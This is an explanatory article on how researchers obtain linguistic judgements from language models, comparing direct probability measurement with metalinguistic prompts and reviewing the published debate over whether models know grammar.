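# Asking language models or reading their probabilities: how to measure linguistic judgements, and when only a prompt will do

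## What are the two ways to get a judgement from a language model?

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Linguists, psychologists and AI evaluators often want a model's judgement about language, such as which of two sentences is grammatical, which ending of a story is more plausible, or whom a pronoun refers to. One way to get it is direct measurement, which means reading the judgement off the probabilities the model assigns to the words or sentences being tested. The other is to use a metalinguistic prompt, a question or instruction in natural language that asks the model for a judgement about a piece of language, such as "Is this sentence grammatical?"

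Linguists have long asked native speakers whether a sentence sounds right and treated their answers as evidence of what they know. Researchers can ask a language model too, but if the developer gives access, they can also read its probabilities directly, which they can't do with a person. Asking a model and reading its probabilities do not always give the same result.

### From tokens to sentences

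A model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The tokens so far make up the context. As *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) sets out, the model computes from the context a score z for every token v in the vocabulary (a "logit"), and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P(v | context) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

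The result is the next-token distribution. To write text, the program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the context and repeats the process. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, call P(token | context) the fundamental unit of the model's computation. Both ways of getting a judgement depend on it.

The probability of a whole sentence, its string probability, is the product of its next-token probabilities. Since a product of many small numbers soon becomes tiny, people work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

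log P(s) = log P(t₁) + log P(t₂ | t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) includes the pair "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the desk". The first five words are identical, so they cancel when we subtract one sentence's log probability from the other's. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the model gives "are" a probability of 0.30 and "is" 0.06 after those five words, and gives "on the desk" a probability of 0.010 after "are" and 0.008 after "is". The verb then adds ln(0.30/0.06) = 1.61 to the difference, and the ending adds ln(0.010/0.008) = 0.22. The grammatical sentence's log probability is higher by 1.83, which makes it about six times as probable as the other.

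Why compare at all, instead of looking at one sentence's probability? Because the number for one sentence means very little. Every extra token multiplies in another factor below one, so long sentences come out less probable than short ones, and a rare word pulls a sentence down however good its grammar is. "He went to the store" ought to be more probable than "Cordelia went to the store", and both are fine English. That example comes from Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, who give the usual practice a formal footing. In their account a string's probability adds up over the messages m that somebody might want to convey, and over whether the grammar comes out right (g = 1) or wrong (g = 0):

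P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

If two strings carry the same message and only one is grammatical, the probability of the message, P(m), is the same for both, so any difference between the strings' probabilities comes from the grammar. This is why minimal pairs are useful. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ only in the feature under test, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The formal definition is a little stricter. One sentence must express a message grammatically, and the other must be a likely attempt at the same message with exactly one error. "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "He went to the store herself" do not meet this definition. A model could give the second a higher probability merely because people refer to someone as "he" far more often than as "Cordelia".

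Evelina Leivada and colleagues object to this comparison because people can judge a sentence without seeing a second one beside it, so a model that needs the comparison already differs from a person. Hu and colleagues reply that messages vary so much in probability that there is no reason to expect one cut-off to separate good from bad strings across unrelated sentences. Failing to find such a cut-off is then poor evidence that a model lacks grammar. This reply seems right as a defence of the comparison, but it leaves open whether models and people judge in the same way.

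An evaluator runs many pairs and counts how often the acceptable sentence gets the higher probability; guessing scores 50%. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) traces the method to a 2016 paper by Tal Linzen and colleagues. The best-known English collection, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 machine-generated pairs, covering 12 grammatical phenomena. The method can also test more than grammar. Hu and Levy compare the probabilities of "arrow" and "interview" as endings for "The archer released the". *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) does something similar with stories about false beliefs, subtracting the log probability of an object's final location ("basket") from that of its original location ("box").

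### One judgement, obtained twice

Direct measurement works on any model whose probabilities we can read. How well asking works depends on how the model was trained. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it continues a question with probable text, which may just as well be another question as an answer. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and answer as an assistant.

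Tuned and base models also need different prompt formats. For tuned models, the evaluator puts the question in a chat template, where special tokens mark the system, user and assistant parts (*Mind the Gap*, 2025). For base models, Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, join the instructions and question into one text ending with "Answer:", so that an answer is the natural continuation. However, Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility*, found that the base models they tried could not reliably follow even an instruction to continue a sentence. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) mostly avoids asking models questions because many smaller models without instruction tuning may be unable to do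 basic question-answering.

The prefix "The keys to the cabinet" is a fair test of subject-verb agreement because the subject is plural but the noun next to the verb is singular. In Hu and Levy's example of the direct measurement, the model continues the prefix alone, and the evaluator compares P("are") with P("is"). In the metalinguistic version, the prompt introduces a sentence, gives the same prefix and ends with the question "What word is most likely to come next?" The evaluator compares the probabilities of the same two words after the question.

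In the invented example above, the probabilities after the bare prefix were 0.30 for "are" and 0.06 for "is", a ratio of five to one. After the question, they might be 0.12 and 0.10. Both contexts favour "are", but the second only slightly. Hu and Levy note that a model that did the task perfectly would have the same distribution in both places, but nothing in how a model is built guarantees this. After a question, the model is predicting how a reply begins, and replies can begin with "The", a quotation mark or "Sure".

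### What the model sees and how the evaluator reads it

In both versions of that example, the evaluator read probabilities and changed only the text shown to the model. What to show the model and how to read its output are separate choices, though people often conflate them, and they can be combined freely.

| | Evaluator reads token probabilities | Evaluator reads generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Model sees the bare string | Compare P("are") with P("is") after the prefix: direct measurement | Let the model write on, and note which verb it produces |
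| Model sees a question about the string | Compare P("Yes") with P("No") as the reply | Let the model answer, and read the answer |

"Prompting versus probabilities" is therefore a misleading label for the debate. Hu and Levy score all their metalinguistic prompts with token probabilities, as do Song and colleagues, and Pasternak (2026) does the same in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*. Lam and colleagues ask their models one yes/no question and read the answer both as the word the model wrote and as the probability of "Yes".

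Some methods fall between the two. Ide and colleagues place a sentence after the statement "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable" and compute the probability of the whole string. The input mentions grammaticality but doesn't ask the model a question.

For the bottom row of the table, how the evaluator reads the answer can matter a good deal. Suppose a tuned model, asked to choose between A and B, gives "Sure" a probability of 0.90 as its first token, "B" 0.06 and "A" 0.04 (invented numbers again). An evaluator who compares only the probabilities of the two letters records B, but if the model then writes "Sure, the answer is A", an evaluator who reads the text records A. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the two methods disagree in six instruction-tuned models. On opinion-survey questions, they disagreed 66.2% of the time for the smallest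 Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% for the largest. The causes included openings like "Sure" and refusals to answer.

Those are old models, and the figure does not hold for every model. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tested a base version of the open model OLMo-2 and a version fine-tuned on example answers. The two readings agreed on 98.8% to 99.9% of replies, depending on the question set and format. Song and colleagues guard against the problem by adding "My answer is" to the end of the prompt, so that the next token has to be the answer or something close to it. Ide and colleagues read generated text for their A/B questions and restrict the output to A or B.

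A probability also carries more information than a word. "Yes" at 0.51 and "Yes" at 0.99 look identical on the page.

### Kinds of question

A forced-choice prompt asks the model to pick one of two sentences or options. Hu and Levy's simplest wording is "Which sentence is a better English sentence?", followed by the two numbered sentences and a request to answer 1 or 2. Song and colleagues ask in one version which sentence is more acceptable, and in another which one the model is more likely to produce.

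In a yes/no prompt, the evaluator shows the model one sentence or reading and asks whether it is acceptable or correct. A minimal pair takes two prompts, one per sentence, and there are different ways to score the answers. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.90 and "No" 0.10 for the good sentence, and "Yes" 0.60 and "No" 0.40 for the bad one. Hu and Levy expect "Yes" to be more probable than "No" for the good sentence and less probable for the bad one, so this model earns half the credit. Ide and colleagues check only which sentence gets the higher share of "Yes", so they count the model as right. Pasternak adds log P("Yes") for the good sentence to log P("No") for the bad one and checks that the sum exceeds that of the opposite pairing. This gives the same verdict as Ide's rule, since both amount to comparing the odds of "Yes" against "No" for the two sentences. A model that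 favours one answer on everything can still succeed under these two rules, but it loses credit under Hu and Levy's. According to *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), this bias varies with the model and the language. Yes/no accuracies from different papers may therefore measure different things.

In a rating prompt, the researcher asks the model for a point on a scale. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation* (Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a five-point scale and averages the ratings, weighting each by its probability. In an invented example, if the model gives the ratings 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.25, the score is 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.60 + 1.60 + 1.25 = 3.70.

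Last, in a free-continuation prompt, the model is asked to continue a text, and a person or a classifier then decides which option the continuation implies. Psycholinguists use the same task with people. The method takes work, and some continuations are unusable. Lam and colleagues checked every output by hand and discarded those that were ambiguous, nonsensical or about both characters at once.

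The choice among these formats affects the result. Tsvilodub and colleagues ran several of them, along with direct scoring of the answer strings, on the same test of non-literal language. A single model's accuracy changed with the method, and no method was best for every model.

### Averaging over both orders

Forced choice has a flaw with a simple partial remedy. A model may lean towards the option that comes first, or towards the token "1", whatever the sentences are. So the evaluator asks twice, with the sentences swapped, and averages. Let S₁ be the grammatical sentence, p₁ the prompt that lists it first and p₂ the prompt that lists it second. The score in Song and colleagues' paper is

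Δ = ½ [ (log P("1" | p₁) − log P("2" | p₁)) + (log P("2" | p₂) − log P("1" | p₂)) ]

Each bracket measures how strongly the model favours S₁, whichever number that prompt gives S₁. A positive Δ means the model prefers the grammatical sentence.

In an invented example, the model gives "1" a probability of 0.70 and "2" a probability of 0.20 when "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" comes first. The first bracket is then ln(0.70/0.20) = 1.25. When the same sentence comes second, the model gives "1" a probability of 0.50 and "2" a probability of 0.40, so the second bracket is ln(0.40/0.50) = −0.22. The average is 0.51, which favours the grammatical sentence.

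An evaluator who used only the second order would have recorded a preference for "is". The two results can be explained by a preference of 0.51 for the right sentence and a separate bias of 0.74 towards the answer "1". In the first order the two add up to 1.25, and in the second they oppose each other and leave −0.22 after rounding. Averaging the two results cancels the bias towards "1" if it is equally strong in both orders.

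The average also hides inconsistent choices. This model answered "1" both times, so it picked a different sentence each time, yet the average counts the item as correct. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) uses the same average and therefore also reports how often the model chooses the same sentence in both orders.

### Why the choice matters

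Researchers using the two methods have reached opposite conclusions about whether language models have learned grammar, even when testing the same sentences. In 2023 Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada asked three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 whether sentences were grammatically correct. The models' accuracy was above chance but low, and their answers were unstable and leaned towards yes. Jennifer Hu, Kyle Mahowald and colleagues replied in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024), which compared probabilities on the same sentences in minimal pairs. Performance was at or near ceiling on most of the constructions, according to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024).

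The usual explanation is that a question tests more than grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues imagine a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". It could know sentence structure as well as any other model and still be unable to answer when asked whether a sentence is grammatical. Researchers use the term "auxiliary task demands" for the abilities a test requires beyond the one it is meant to measure.

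That is a reason to measure probabilities directly where they are available, and *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) describes sentence probability as still the most common method for testing grammaticality. But probabilities are not always available. OpenAI removed access to arbitrary token probabilities from one of its models, and an evaluator of a closed model may have only its answers to work with. Some judgements are also hard to express as a comparison of strings. Hu and Levy give the example of asking which of two sentences is more plausible in meaning but less well formed.

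## What did the first comparisons find, and what does a wrong answer show?

By 2023 researchers were drawing broad conclusions about language models from their answers to questions. Hu and Levy wanted to know whether such answers matched the models' probabilities. They tested six models on four tasks, using one direct measurement and three metalinguistic prompts in each.

### Six models, four tasks

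Three of the models were versions of Google's Flan-T5, with 80 million, 780 million and 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The other three were OpenAI's text-curie-001 (a version of GPT-3) and the later text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI tuned text-davinci-002 on example answers and trained text-davinci-003 further by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. Hu and Levy left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not give access to their token probabilities. All six models are old and most are small, so their scores are now of historical interest.

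For Flan-T5, the direct measurement only approximated a sentence's probability. These models learned to fill gaps in text, so Hu and Levy hid each word in turn and added up the log probabilities of the hidden words.

Each of the three prompts moved the task further from simply continuing a text. The simple question about the archer ends with the words "The archer released the", so the first word of the reply is also the next word of the sentence. The instruction prompt keeps that order but opens by telling the model that it is a helpful writing assistant. A model could do well on either of these by continuing the sentence, even if it ignored the request. The complex question gives the fragment first, then asks which word is more likely to come next, and ends with "Answer:", so the model has to refer back to the fragment.

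The easiest task was to predict the last word of a sentence. Hu and Levy used 384 plain factual sentences, such as "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large wings", and 222 items made from March 2023 news articles, which were too recent to be in the models' training data. The score was the log probability of the true last word. Another task used 395 pairs of sentences, with one sentence ending in a plausible word and the other in an implausible one, such as "arrow" and "interview".

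The remaining two tasks tested grammar on the same minimal pairs, 345 from a test collection named SyntaxGym and 390 from BLiMP. The sentence judgement task used yes/no prompts, and the sentence comparison task used forced-choice prompts. The direct measurement gives the same score on both tasks because it compares the two sentences' probabilities in each case.

### Accuracy and agreement

Direct measurement nearly always gave the best scores. When predicting the last word, however, the smallest Flan-T5 did best with the instruction prompt, and the largest did fairly well with the complex question. The two davinci models also did fairly well with the complex question when choosing between two words.

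Every model that scored above chance on grammar was more accurate when the prompt showed both sentences than when it showed one. Hu and Levy count this in favour of minimal pairs. But some of the improvement may come from the scoring, because a bias towards one answer lowers the yes/no score used for single sentences but largely cancels out of the forced-choice score used for pairs.

They also checked whether the methods agreed item by item. For each pair, they calculated the difference in log probability between the better and the worse option, once from the direct measurement and once from each prompt, and correlated the two sets of differences. For last-word prediction, they correlated the log probabilities of the true word. The table gives the results, averaged over models and collections.

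| Task | Simple question | Instruction | Complex question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Choose between two last words | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Judge one sentence | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Compare two sentences | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The squared correlation, which is the share of variation that two measures have in common, is about 62% in the top left corner and about 4% for judgements of single sentences. Most of this drop comes from differences between tasks. The wording of the prompt affects agreement when the model predicts or chooses a word, but hardly at all for grammar, where agreement is poor throughout. Two methods can correlate poorly even if both prefer the right sentence on every item, because they can still disagree about which preferences are strong.

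Hu and Levy acknowledge that they tried only three kinds of prompt, gave the models no worked examples and tested no chat models, and that others may be unable to reproduce the results from OpenAI's closed models. In a small trial in Mandarin Chinese, they also found one case where prompts did better than direct measurement. When text-davinci-003 had to compare two sentences, the prompts were right about 80% of the time and direct measurement about 60%. They suggest that the model, which OpenAI had optimised for English, was bad at scoring a Chinese sentence with nothing in front of it, and that the Chinese text of the prompt helped. If so, direct measurement also requires an additional skill, since the model has to infer from the sentence alone what sort of text it is processing.

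They conclude only that a model's failure on a metalinguistic prompt about a piece of grammar is not conclusive evidence that the model doesn't know that grammar. They do not reject prompting in general, and some larger models that researchers have tested since then do better when asked.

### Eighty sentences, ten times each

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) reported the best-known failure of this kind the same year, in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*. They tested eight grammatical phenomena, including adverb order and centre embedding, which nests one clause inside another, with five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each. They asked text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?", ten times for every sentence, which gave 2,400 answers. Eighty native speakers of English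 each judged the ten sentences for one phenomenon, also ten times per sentence.

The models' accuracy was 0.590, 0.556 and 0.570, where chance is 0.5. None beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences, because the models mostly said yes, in 74.7% of all answers and 89.1% of those from text-davinci-003. People were much more accurate on these sentences, but the study found no significant difference between people and models on the grammatical ones. Together, text-davinci-003's 89.1% yes rate and 0.556 accuracy imply that it said yes to about 95% of the grammatical sentences and 84% of the ungrammatical ones.

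The models' answers also changed from one repetition to the next. Dentella and colleagues count oscillations, where an answer differs from the previous answer to the same sentence, and deviations, where an answer differs from the majority of the ten. Five yeses followed by five noes give one oscillation and five deviations, while strict alternation gives nine oscillations and five deviations. They estimate that an answer differed from the previous one between 18% and 26% of the time, and that the average sentence had 1.84 deviations out of a possible five. People were steadier on ungrammatical sentences and, unlike the models, became steadier still as they went along.

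Dentella and colleagues infer that no rule, right or wrong, guided the models' answers. But random sampling can explain at least part of the variation in those answers. The program picks each token at random from the model's probability distribution, so an answer can change while the distribution stays the same. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.87 every time, two answers in a row will differ in 2 × 0.87 × 0.13 = 23% of cases, about the rate they found. They reply that randomness in a reliable system should affect only the wording of an answer, not its truth. That is a reasonable requirement for a product, but it doesn't show that the preference behind the answers was unstable.

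Keeping only the majority answer for each sentence raised the share of yes answers to 85.0%, so noise was not the main problem.

### The same constructions, read from probabilities

In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues paired each of the 80 sentences with another to form a minimal pair, and compared the probabilities that text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 assigned to the two. Both models scored at or near 100% on everything except centre embedding, where people had also done badly, with 47.1% accuracy. The review *Language Models as Models of Language* concludes that the negative results of 2023 need strong qualification.

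They also compared the models with people sentence by sentence. They used surprisal, the negative log probability of a string, which is higher for less probable strings. More people tended to accept a sentence when its surprisal was lower relative to its partner's, with correlations of −0.74 for text-davinci-002 and −0.67 for text-davinci-003. These correlations are better evidence of agreement with people than the accuracy scores are, because they cover the cases on which people disagree with each other.

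Dentella and colleagues marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of their participants accepted it. They also marked sentences with singular "themselves" as errors, though many speakers use it that way. Some of the models' "yes" answers that were scored as wrong may therefore have been defensible judgements about English.

Finally, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues noticed that the participants, unlike the models, had been told to press C for correct and N for not correct. They added this instruction to the prompt and asked again. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which the original study had not covered, now did better than people under the original marking. The bias towards yes disappeared in every model except text-davinci-002, yet both davinci models stayed near chance.

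The result for text-davinci-003 is the most useful in the exchange. A small change of wording removed the model's bias towards yes, but its answers were still inaccurate, even though it was close to perfect on the same constructions when measured directly. The bias therefore cannot fully explain its wrong answers.

### Did people and models face the same test?

In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) object that more than half of the sentences in the re-test were new. They also point out that people had been shown only single sentences, not the pairs. The claim that the models were "human-like" therefore rested on comparing two different kinds of measurement, which Hu and Levy had shown don't give the same results.

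They then looked for a cut-off in surprisal to separate the good sentences from the bad. The best cut-off classified 60% of the sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003, almost the same as the models had achieved when asked.

The match is weaker evidence against the model than it looks, because a long sentence has a high total surprisal however good its grammar is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each token adds 4 units and a grammatical error adds 6 more. A correct sentence of 25 tokens then has a surprisal of 100, and a faulty one of 8 tokens has 38. Any cut-off that rejects the faulty sentence also rejects the correct one, even though the error raised the faulty one's surprisal. A model with flawless grammar would fail this test if the sentences varied enough in length, and sentences with several nested clauses are long.

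Their demand for a common task is harder to answer, and other researchers have met it by prompting a model. In *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*, Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024) gave ChatGPT three tasks that Jon Sprouse, Carson Schütze and Diogo Almeida had given to 936 people in 2013. The materials were 2,355 sentences from a linguistics journal, illustrating 148 contrasts between a better and a worse construction. In the forced-choice task, ChatGPT picked the better sentence 88% of the time, and people 89%. Qiu and colleagues used a version of ChatGPT from February 2023, the month Dentella and colleagues recorded an accuracy of 57%.

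Qiu and colleagues also had ChatGPT rate sentences one at a time on a seven-point scale. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.72, and the better construction got the higher average rating in 141 of the 148 contrasts. ChatGPT could evidently grade a sentence without seeing the one it was paired with. A yes/no question also requires a cutoff between acceptable and unacceptable, and the models may have put that cutoff in a different place from the linguists.

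The two studies used different sentences, so the difference between 57% and 88% can't all be attributed to the format of the question. The 148 contrasts are a broad sample from the journal, while psycholinguists study several of the eight phenomena because readers misjudge them. ChatGPT and people also didn't always make mistakes on the same items. Their rates of choosing the better sentence correlated at only 0.39 across the forced-choice items.

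The original study had its own double standard, which favoured people. The sentences included two attention checks, "The new door is red" and a scrambled version of it. Dentella and colleagues removed the data of the fourteen people who failed these checks, but they describe no such screening for the models. If text-davinci-003 had accepted the scrambled sentence, the same rule would have excluded it, and its other answers could not have been used as evidence about adverbs.

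Leivada and colleagues also object to how the re-test scored written answers. A model that was supposed to reply C or N wrote "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", and the re-test counted this as a correct C. They are right that nobody would accept such a reply from a person.

### Auxiliary task demands

Dentella and colleagues anticipated the objection that the models did not understand the question. They reply that a system normally displays a warning when it cannot carry out a request, and that they saw none. This defence is weak, because a model that misinterprets a question would have no reason to display a warning. They also argue, much more convincingly, that if defenders of the models may reject any test that people pass and models fail, no result can count against the claim that models have human-like language.

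One solution is to predict which models an unsuitable test should hurt most, and then check. Hu and Frank (2024) did this for auxiliary task demands in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. The idea comes from developmental psychology. A child may fail a test only because the question is confusing or there is too much to remember. Bigger numbers make an arithmetic test harder without changing what it tests, whereas turning the sums into word problems adds a demand, because the test now also measures reading.

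A weak model that fails only because it lacks the ability should do equally badly whatever the method. But if the method's demands cause the failure, the more demanding method should lower weak models' scores a lot and strong models' scores only a little. Hu and Frank looked for this pattern in 13 base models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, from the Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama-2 and Mistral families.

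They compared direct measurement with a metalinguistic prompt for two abilities, predicting the last word of a passage and judging grammaticality. They tested grammaticality on 650 pairs from BLiMP and on the pairs that Hu, Mahowald and colleagues had built. For two kinds of reasoning, they compared scoring a fixed set of answers with having the model write its own. The materials were trick questions and puzzles with rows of digits. In one trick question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 comes to mind first.

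They measured the gap between methods in log odds when the score was an accuracy. In an invented example, a small model is right on 80% of pairs by direct measurement and on 55% when asked. The gap is ln(0.80/0.20) − ln(0.55/0.45) = 1.39 − 0.20 = 1.19. If a large model scores 85% and 75%, its gap is 1.73 − 1.10 = 0.63, about half the small model's.

Real gaps shrank with model size in much the same way, but not for every task or model family. The link between size and gap was clear for word prediction (p = 0.005) and the digit puzzles (p = 0.009), only just significant for grammaticality (p = 0.046), and not significant for the trick questions. On grammaticality, the gap stayed roughly constant in the Pythia and OLMo families, where models of every size answered at about chance when asked. On the trick questions, the larger models strongly preferred the tempting wrong answer even when they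 only had to choose between answers, so a less demanding method doesn't always reveal a hidden ability.

Hu and Frank also tested one OLMo model with 7 billion parameters at ten points in its training. On word prediction, the direct score rose early and levelled off, while the prompted score kept rising. This is the more convincing evidence because it compares earlier and later states of the same model, so differences between model families can't explain the result.

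These results answer the charge that the defence is unfalsifiable, since the gaps might not have shrunk. They don't show how much of any particular failure comes from the question. All 13 models were base models, which hadn't been trained to answer questions, and each metalinguistic task used a single prompt. Hu and Frank also admit that their notion of a demand is informal. They counted a method as less demanding if it resembled what the model was trained to do or if it narrowed the possible answers. A higher score is also not necessarily more accurate, because a model may prefer the right sentence for reasons unrelated to grammar.

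### Does a model have competence apart from its behaviour?

Linguists have long distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, how the speaker uses that knowledge on a particular occasion. For example, people stumble over "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" (Katzir 2023, *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*) because it strains their working memory, but they can often work it out given more time. Hu and Levy propose a parallel for models, in which string probabilities correspond to competence and answers to prompts correspond to performance.

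Katzir thinks that models have no such division and that their behaviour "directly reflects" their competence, so a failure is a failure of competence. Katzir asked GPT-3.5 what the mouse did in a similar sentence. The model called the sentence nonsensical, and repeated this when told to think a bit longer. Katzir concludes that "further time and resources are of no use" to a model. Hu and Levy take the underlying point to be that a model's weights and the preceding text completely determine the next-token distribution. Tiredness or distraction therefore can't interfere with how the model applies what it has learned.

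Even if all of that is true, it doesn't settle what a wrong answer shows. A sentence and a question about the sentence are different inputs, and a model can handle one well and the other badly. When text-davinci-003 ranks nearly every pair correctly but answers questions about the same constructions at chance, we can agree with Katzir that its competence at answering is at fault. But its probabilities still distinguish the good sentence from the bad one, so its wrong answers don't show that it can't tell them apart. An evaluator can make this argument without using the word "competence".

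The claim about time is too strong as well. Telling GPT-3.5 to think longer did not make it do any more computation before it began to reply. Hu and Levy point out that models can correct some errors if they write out their reasoning before answering, or if the prompt contains worked examples.

A more modest version of the distinction needs no theory of what goes on inside a model. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* credits the psychologist Chaz Firestone with arguing that performance can misrepresent competence because researchers give a task to people and to machines in different ways. The missing instruction to press C or N was one such difference.

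Katzir raises another objection, this time to using probabilities. People can tell an unlikely sentence from an ungrammatical one, but Katzir argues that a model can judge a sentence only by how likely it is. Katzir gave GPT-4 the beginning "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday" and asked whether "are" or "destroys" was the better next word. It chose "are", which is common but ungrammatical here. This evidence is also an answer to a question, so it is open to the same doubts as the other answers. The two words also differ in far more than number, and a minimal pair would have compared "destroys" with "destroy". But Katzir is right that a probability is not in itself a judgement of grammaticality.

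Some linguists reject the idea that we can learn about human language from these models. Futrell and Mahowald had defended the idea, and *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) replies that human language is a computational system that works in a fundamentally different way from the models. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model prefers doesn't need to settle that argument.

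### How much is one wrong answer worth?

How much we learn from a wrong answer depends on how often a model that knows the grammar would still give one. Suppose we think a model is equally likely to have learned a contrast or not, and that if it hasn't, it answers at random and is wrong half the time. If we treat text-davinci-003's near-perfect accuracy when measured by probabilities as knowledge, that model answered wrongly 44% of the time on things it knew. At that error rate, one wrong answer lowers the chance that the model has learned the contrast from 50% to 0.44/(0.44 + 0.50) = 47%, so we learn almost nothing. If a model instead answered correctly 95% of the time when it knew the contrast (an invented figure), one wrong answer would lower the chance to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.50) = 9%.

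Errors by a model that usually answers such questions well are therefore much stronger evidence than the errors of 2022 and 2023 were. An evaluator can check how well a model usually answers by asking it the same question about sentences for which nobody disputes the answer, as Dentella and colleagues did with their human participants.

A bias toward one answer also makes that answer weaker evidence than the other. Text-davinci-003's answer was yes for about 95% of the grammatical sentences and 84% of the ungrammatical ones, so a yes was almost no evidence that a sentence was grammatical. A no was rare, but it was about three times as likely for an ungrammatical sentence as for a grammatical one. The answers therefore carried some information about grammar, though this is hard to see from the model's accuracy of 0.556.

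## What else does a sentence's probability reflect?

Direct measurement avoids having to ask the model a question, but a sentence's probability depends on more than grammar. Katzir's objection that a probability is not a judgement of grammaticality has a long history. In 1957 Noam Chomsky observed that people find "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" grammatical and the same words in reverse order ungrammatical, although nobody had any reason to say either. Futrell (2026) uses a new version of this pair in a set of slides. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives "Flavorless sour thoughts dream angrily" a probability of about 2⁻⁹⁰ and the reversed string about 2⁻⁹³. The grammatical order is about eight times as probable, but many sentences with everyday grammatical mistakes are far more probable than either string.

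### A common error and a rare sentence

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* gives a pair of sentences in which grammaticality and probability don't match. Both begin "The key to the cabinets". One continues "are on the table", an agreement error that people often make when a plural noun comes just before the verb. The other continues "was so thoroughly rusted that it was impossible to fit into the keyhole", which is grammatical but which hardly anyone would say.

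The table adds the correct form of the short sentence and gives each continuation invented probabilities.

| After "The key to the cabinets" | Grammatical? | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is on the table" | Yes | 0.20 × 0.03 | 0.006 |
| "are on the table" | No | 0.02 × 0.03 | 0.0006 |
| "was so thoroughly rusted…" | Yes | 13 words at 0.2 each | 0.0000000008 |

The error makes the short sentence a tenth as probable, so comparing it with its correct form gives the right result. But the faulty sentence is still about 700,000 times as probable as the one about the rusty key.

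### Messages and errors

Hu and colleagues explain such cases by adding an assumption about errors to their formula for string probability. Some messages are much more common than others, and a person expressing any of them has a small probability ε of making one of K possible errors. Each further error multiplies the probability by another small factor, so strings with several errors contribute little.

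The account allows each message exactly one grammatical string. Hu and colleagues count a choice of wording as part of the message, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" are two messages. A string with several meanings, such as one with an ambiguous pronoun, still counts as one message.

Under these assumptions, the probability of a grammatical string g is roughly the probability of its message, P(m_g). The probability of an ungrammatical string u is roughly ε/K times the probability of the message it was most likely meant to express, P(m_u). Dividing one by the other gives

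P(g) / P(u) ≈ (K / ε) × P(m_g) / P(m_u)

In a minimal pair the two messages are the same, so the last fraction equals one and only K/ε remains. If ε is 0.01 and K is 10 (invented values), the grammatical sentence is 1,000 times as probable as the other. With the same values, if two sentences are unrelated, the ungrammatical one is more probable whenever its message is more than 1,000 times as common as the other's.

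Two sentences can look like a minimal pair but express different messages. Hu and colleagues combined "The" or "A" with "moon" or "moons" and "emerge" or "emerges" to make eight strings, three of them grammatical. GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to the grammatical "The moons emerge". These strings differ by one letter, but people mostly talk about one moon, so "The moon emerge" is more likely a slip for "The moon emerges" than for "The moons emerge". Anyone building minimal pairs should therefore consider what the writer of the ungrammatical sentence most probably meant.

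The derivation also assumes that errors are about equally rare whatever the message. Hu and colleagues mention one likely exception, sentences with several clauses nested inside each other, where people may make errors more often.

### Testing the account

Hu and colleagues predict that the probabilities of the two sentences in a minimal pair rise and fall together across pairs, because both depend on the message the sentences share. If probability depended on grammar alone, all ungrammatical strings would have about the same probability, close to zero. They tested their predictions on about 280,000 pairs in English and Mandarin Chinese, using GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B for English and two other models for Chinese. The log probabilities of the paired sentences were strongly and positively correlated in both languages. The correlation was generally weaker when the two sentences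 differed more in meaning, which they estimated with a separate model that turns sentences into vectors.

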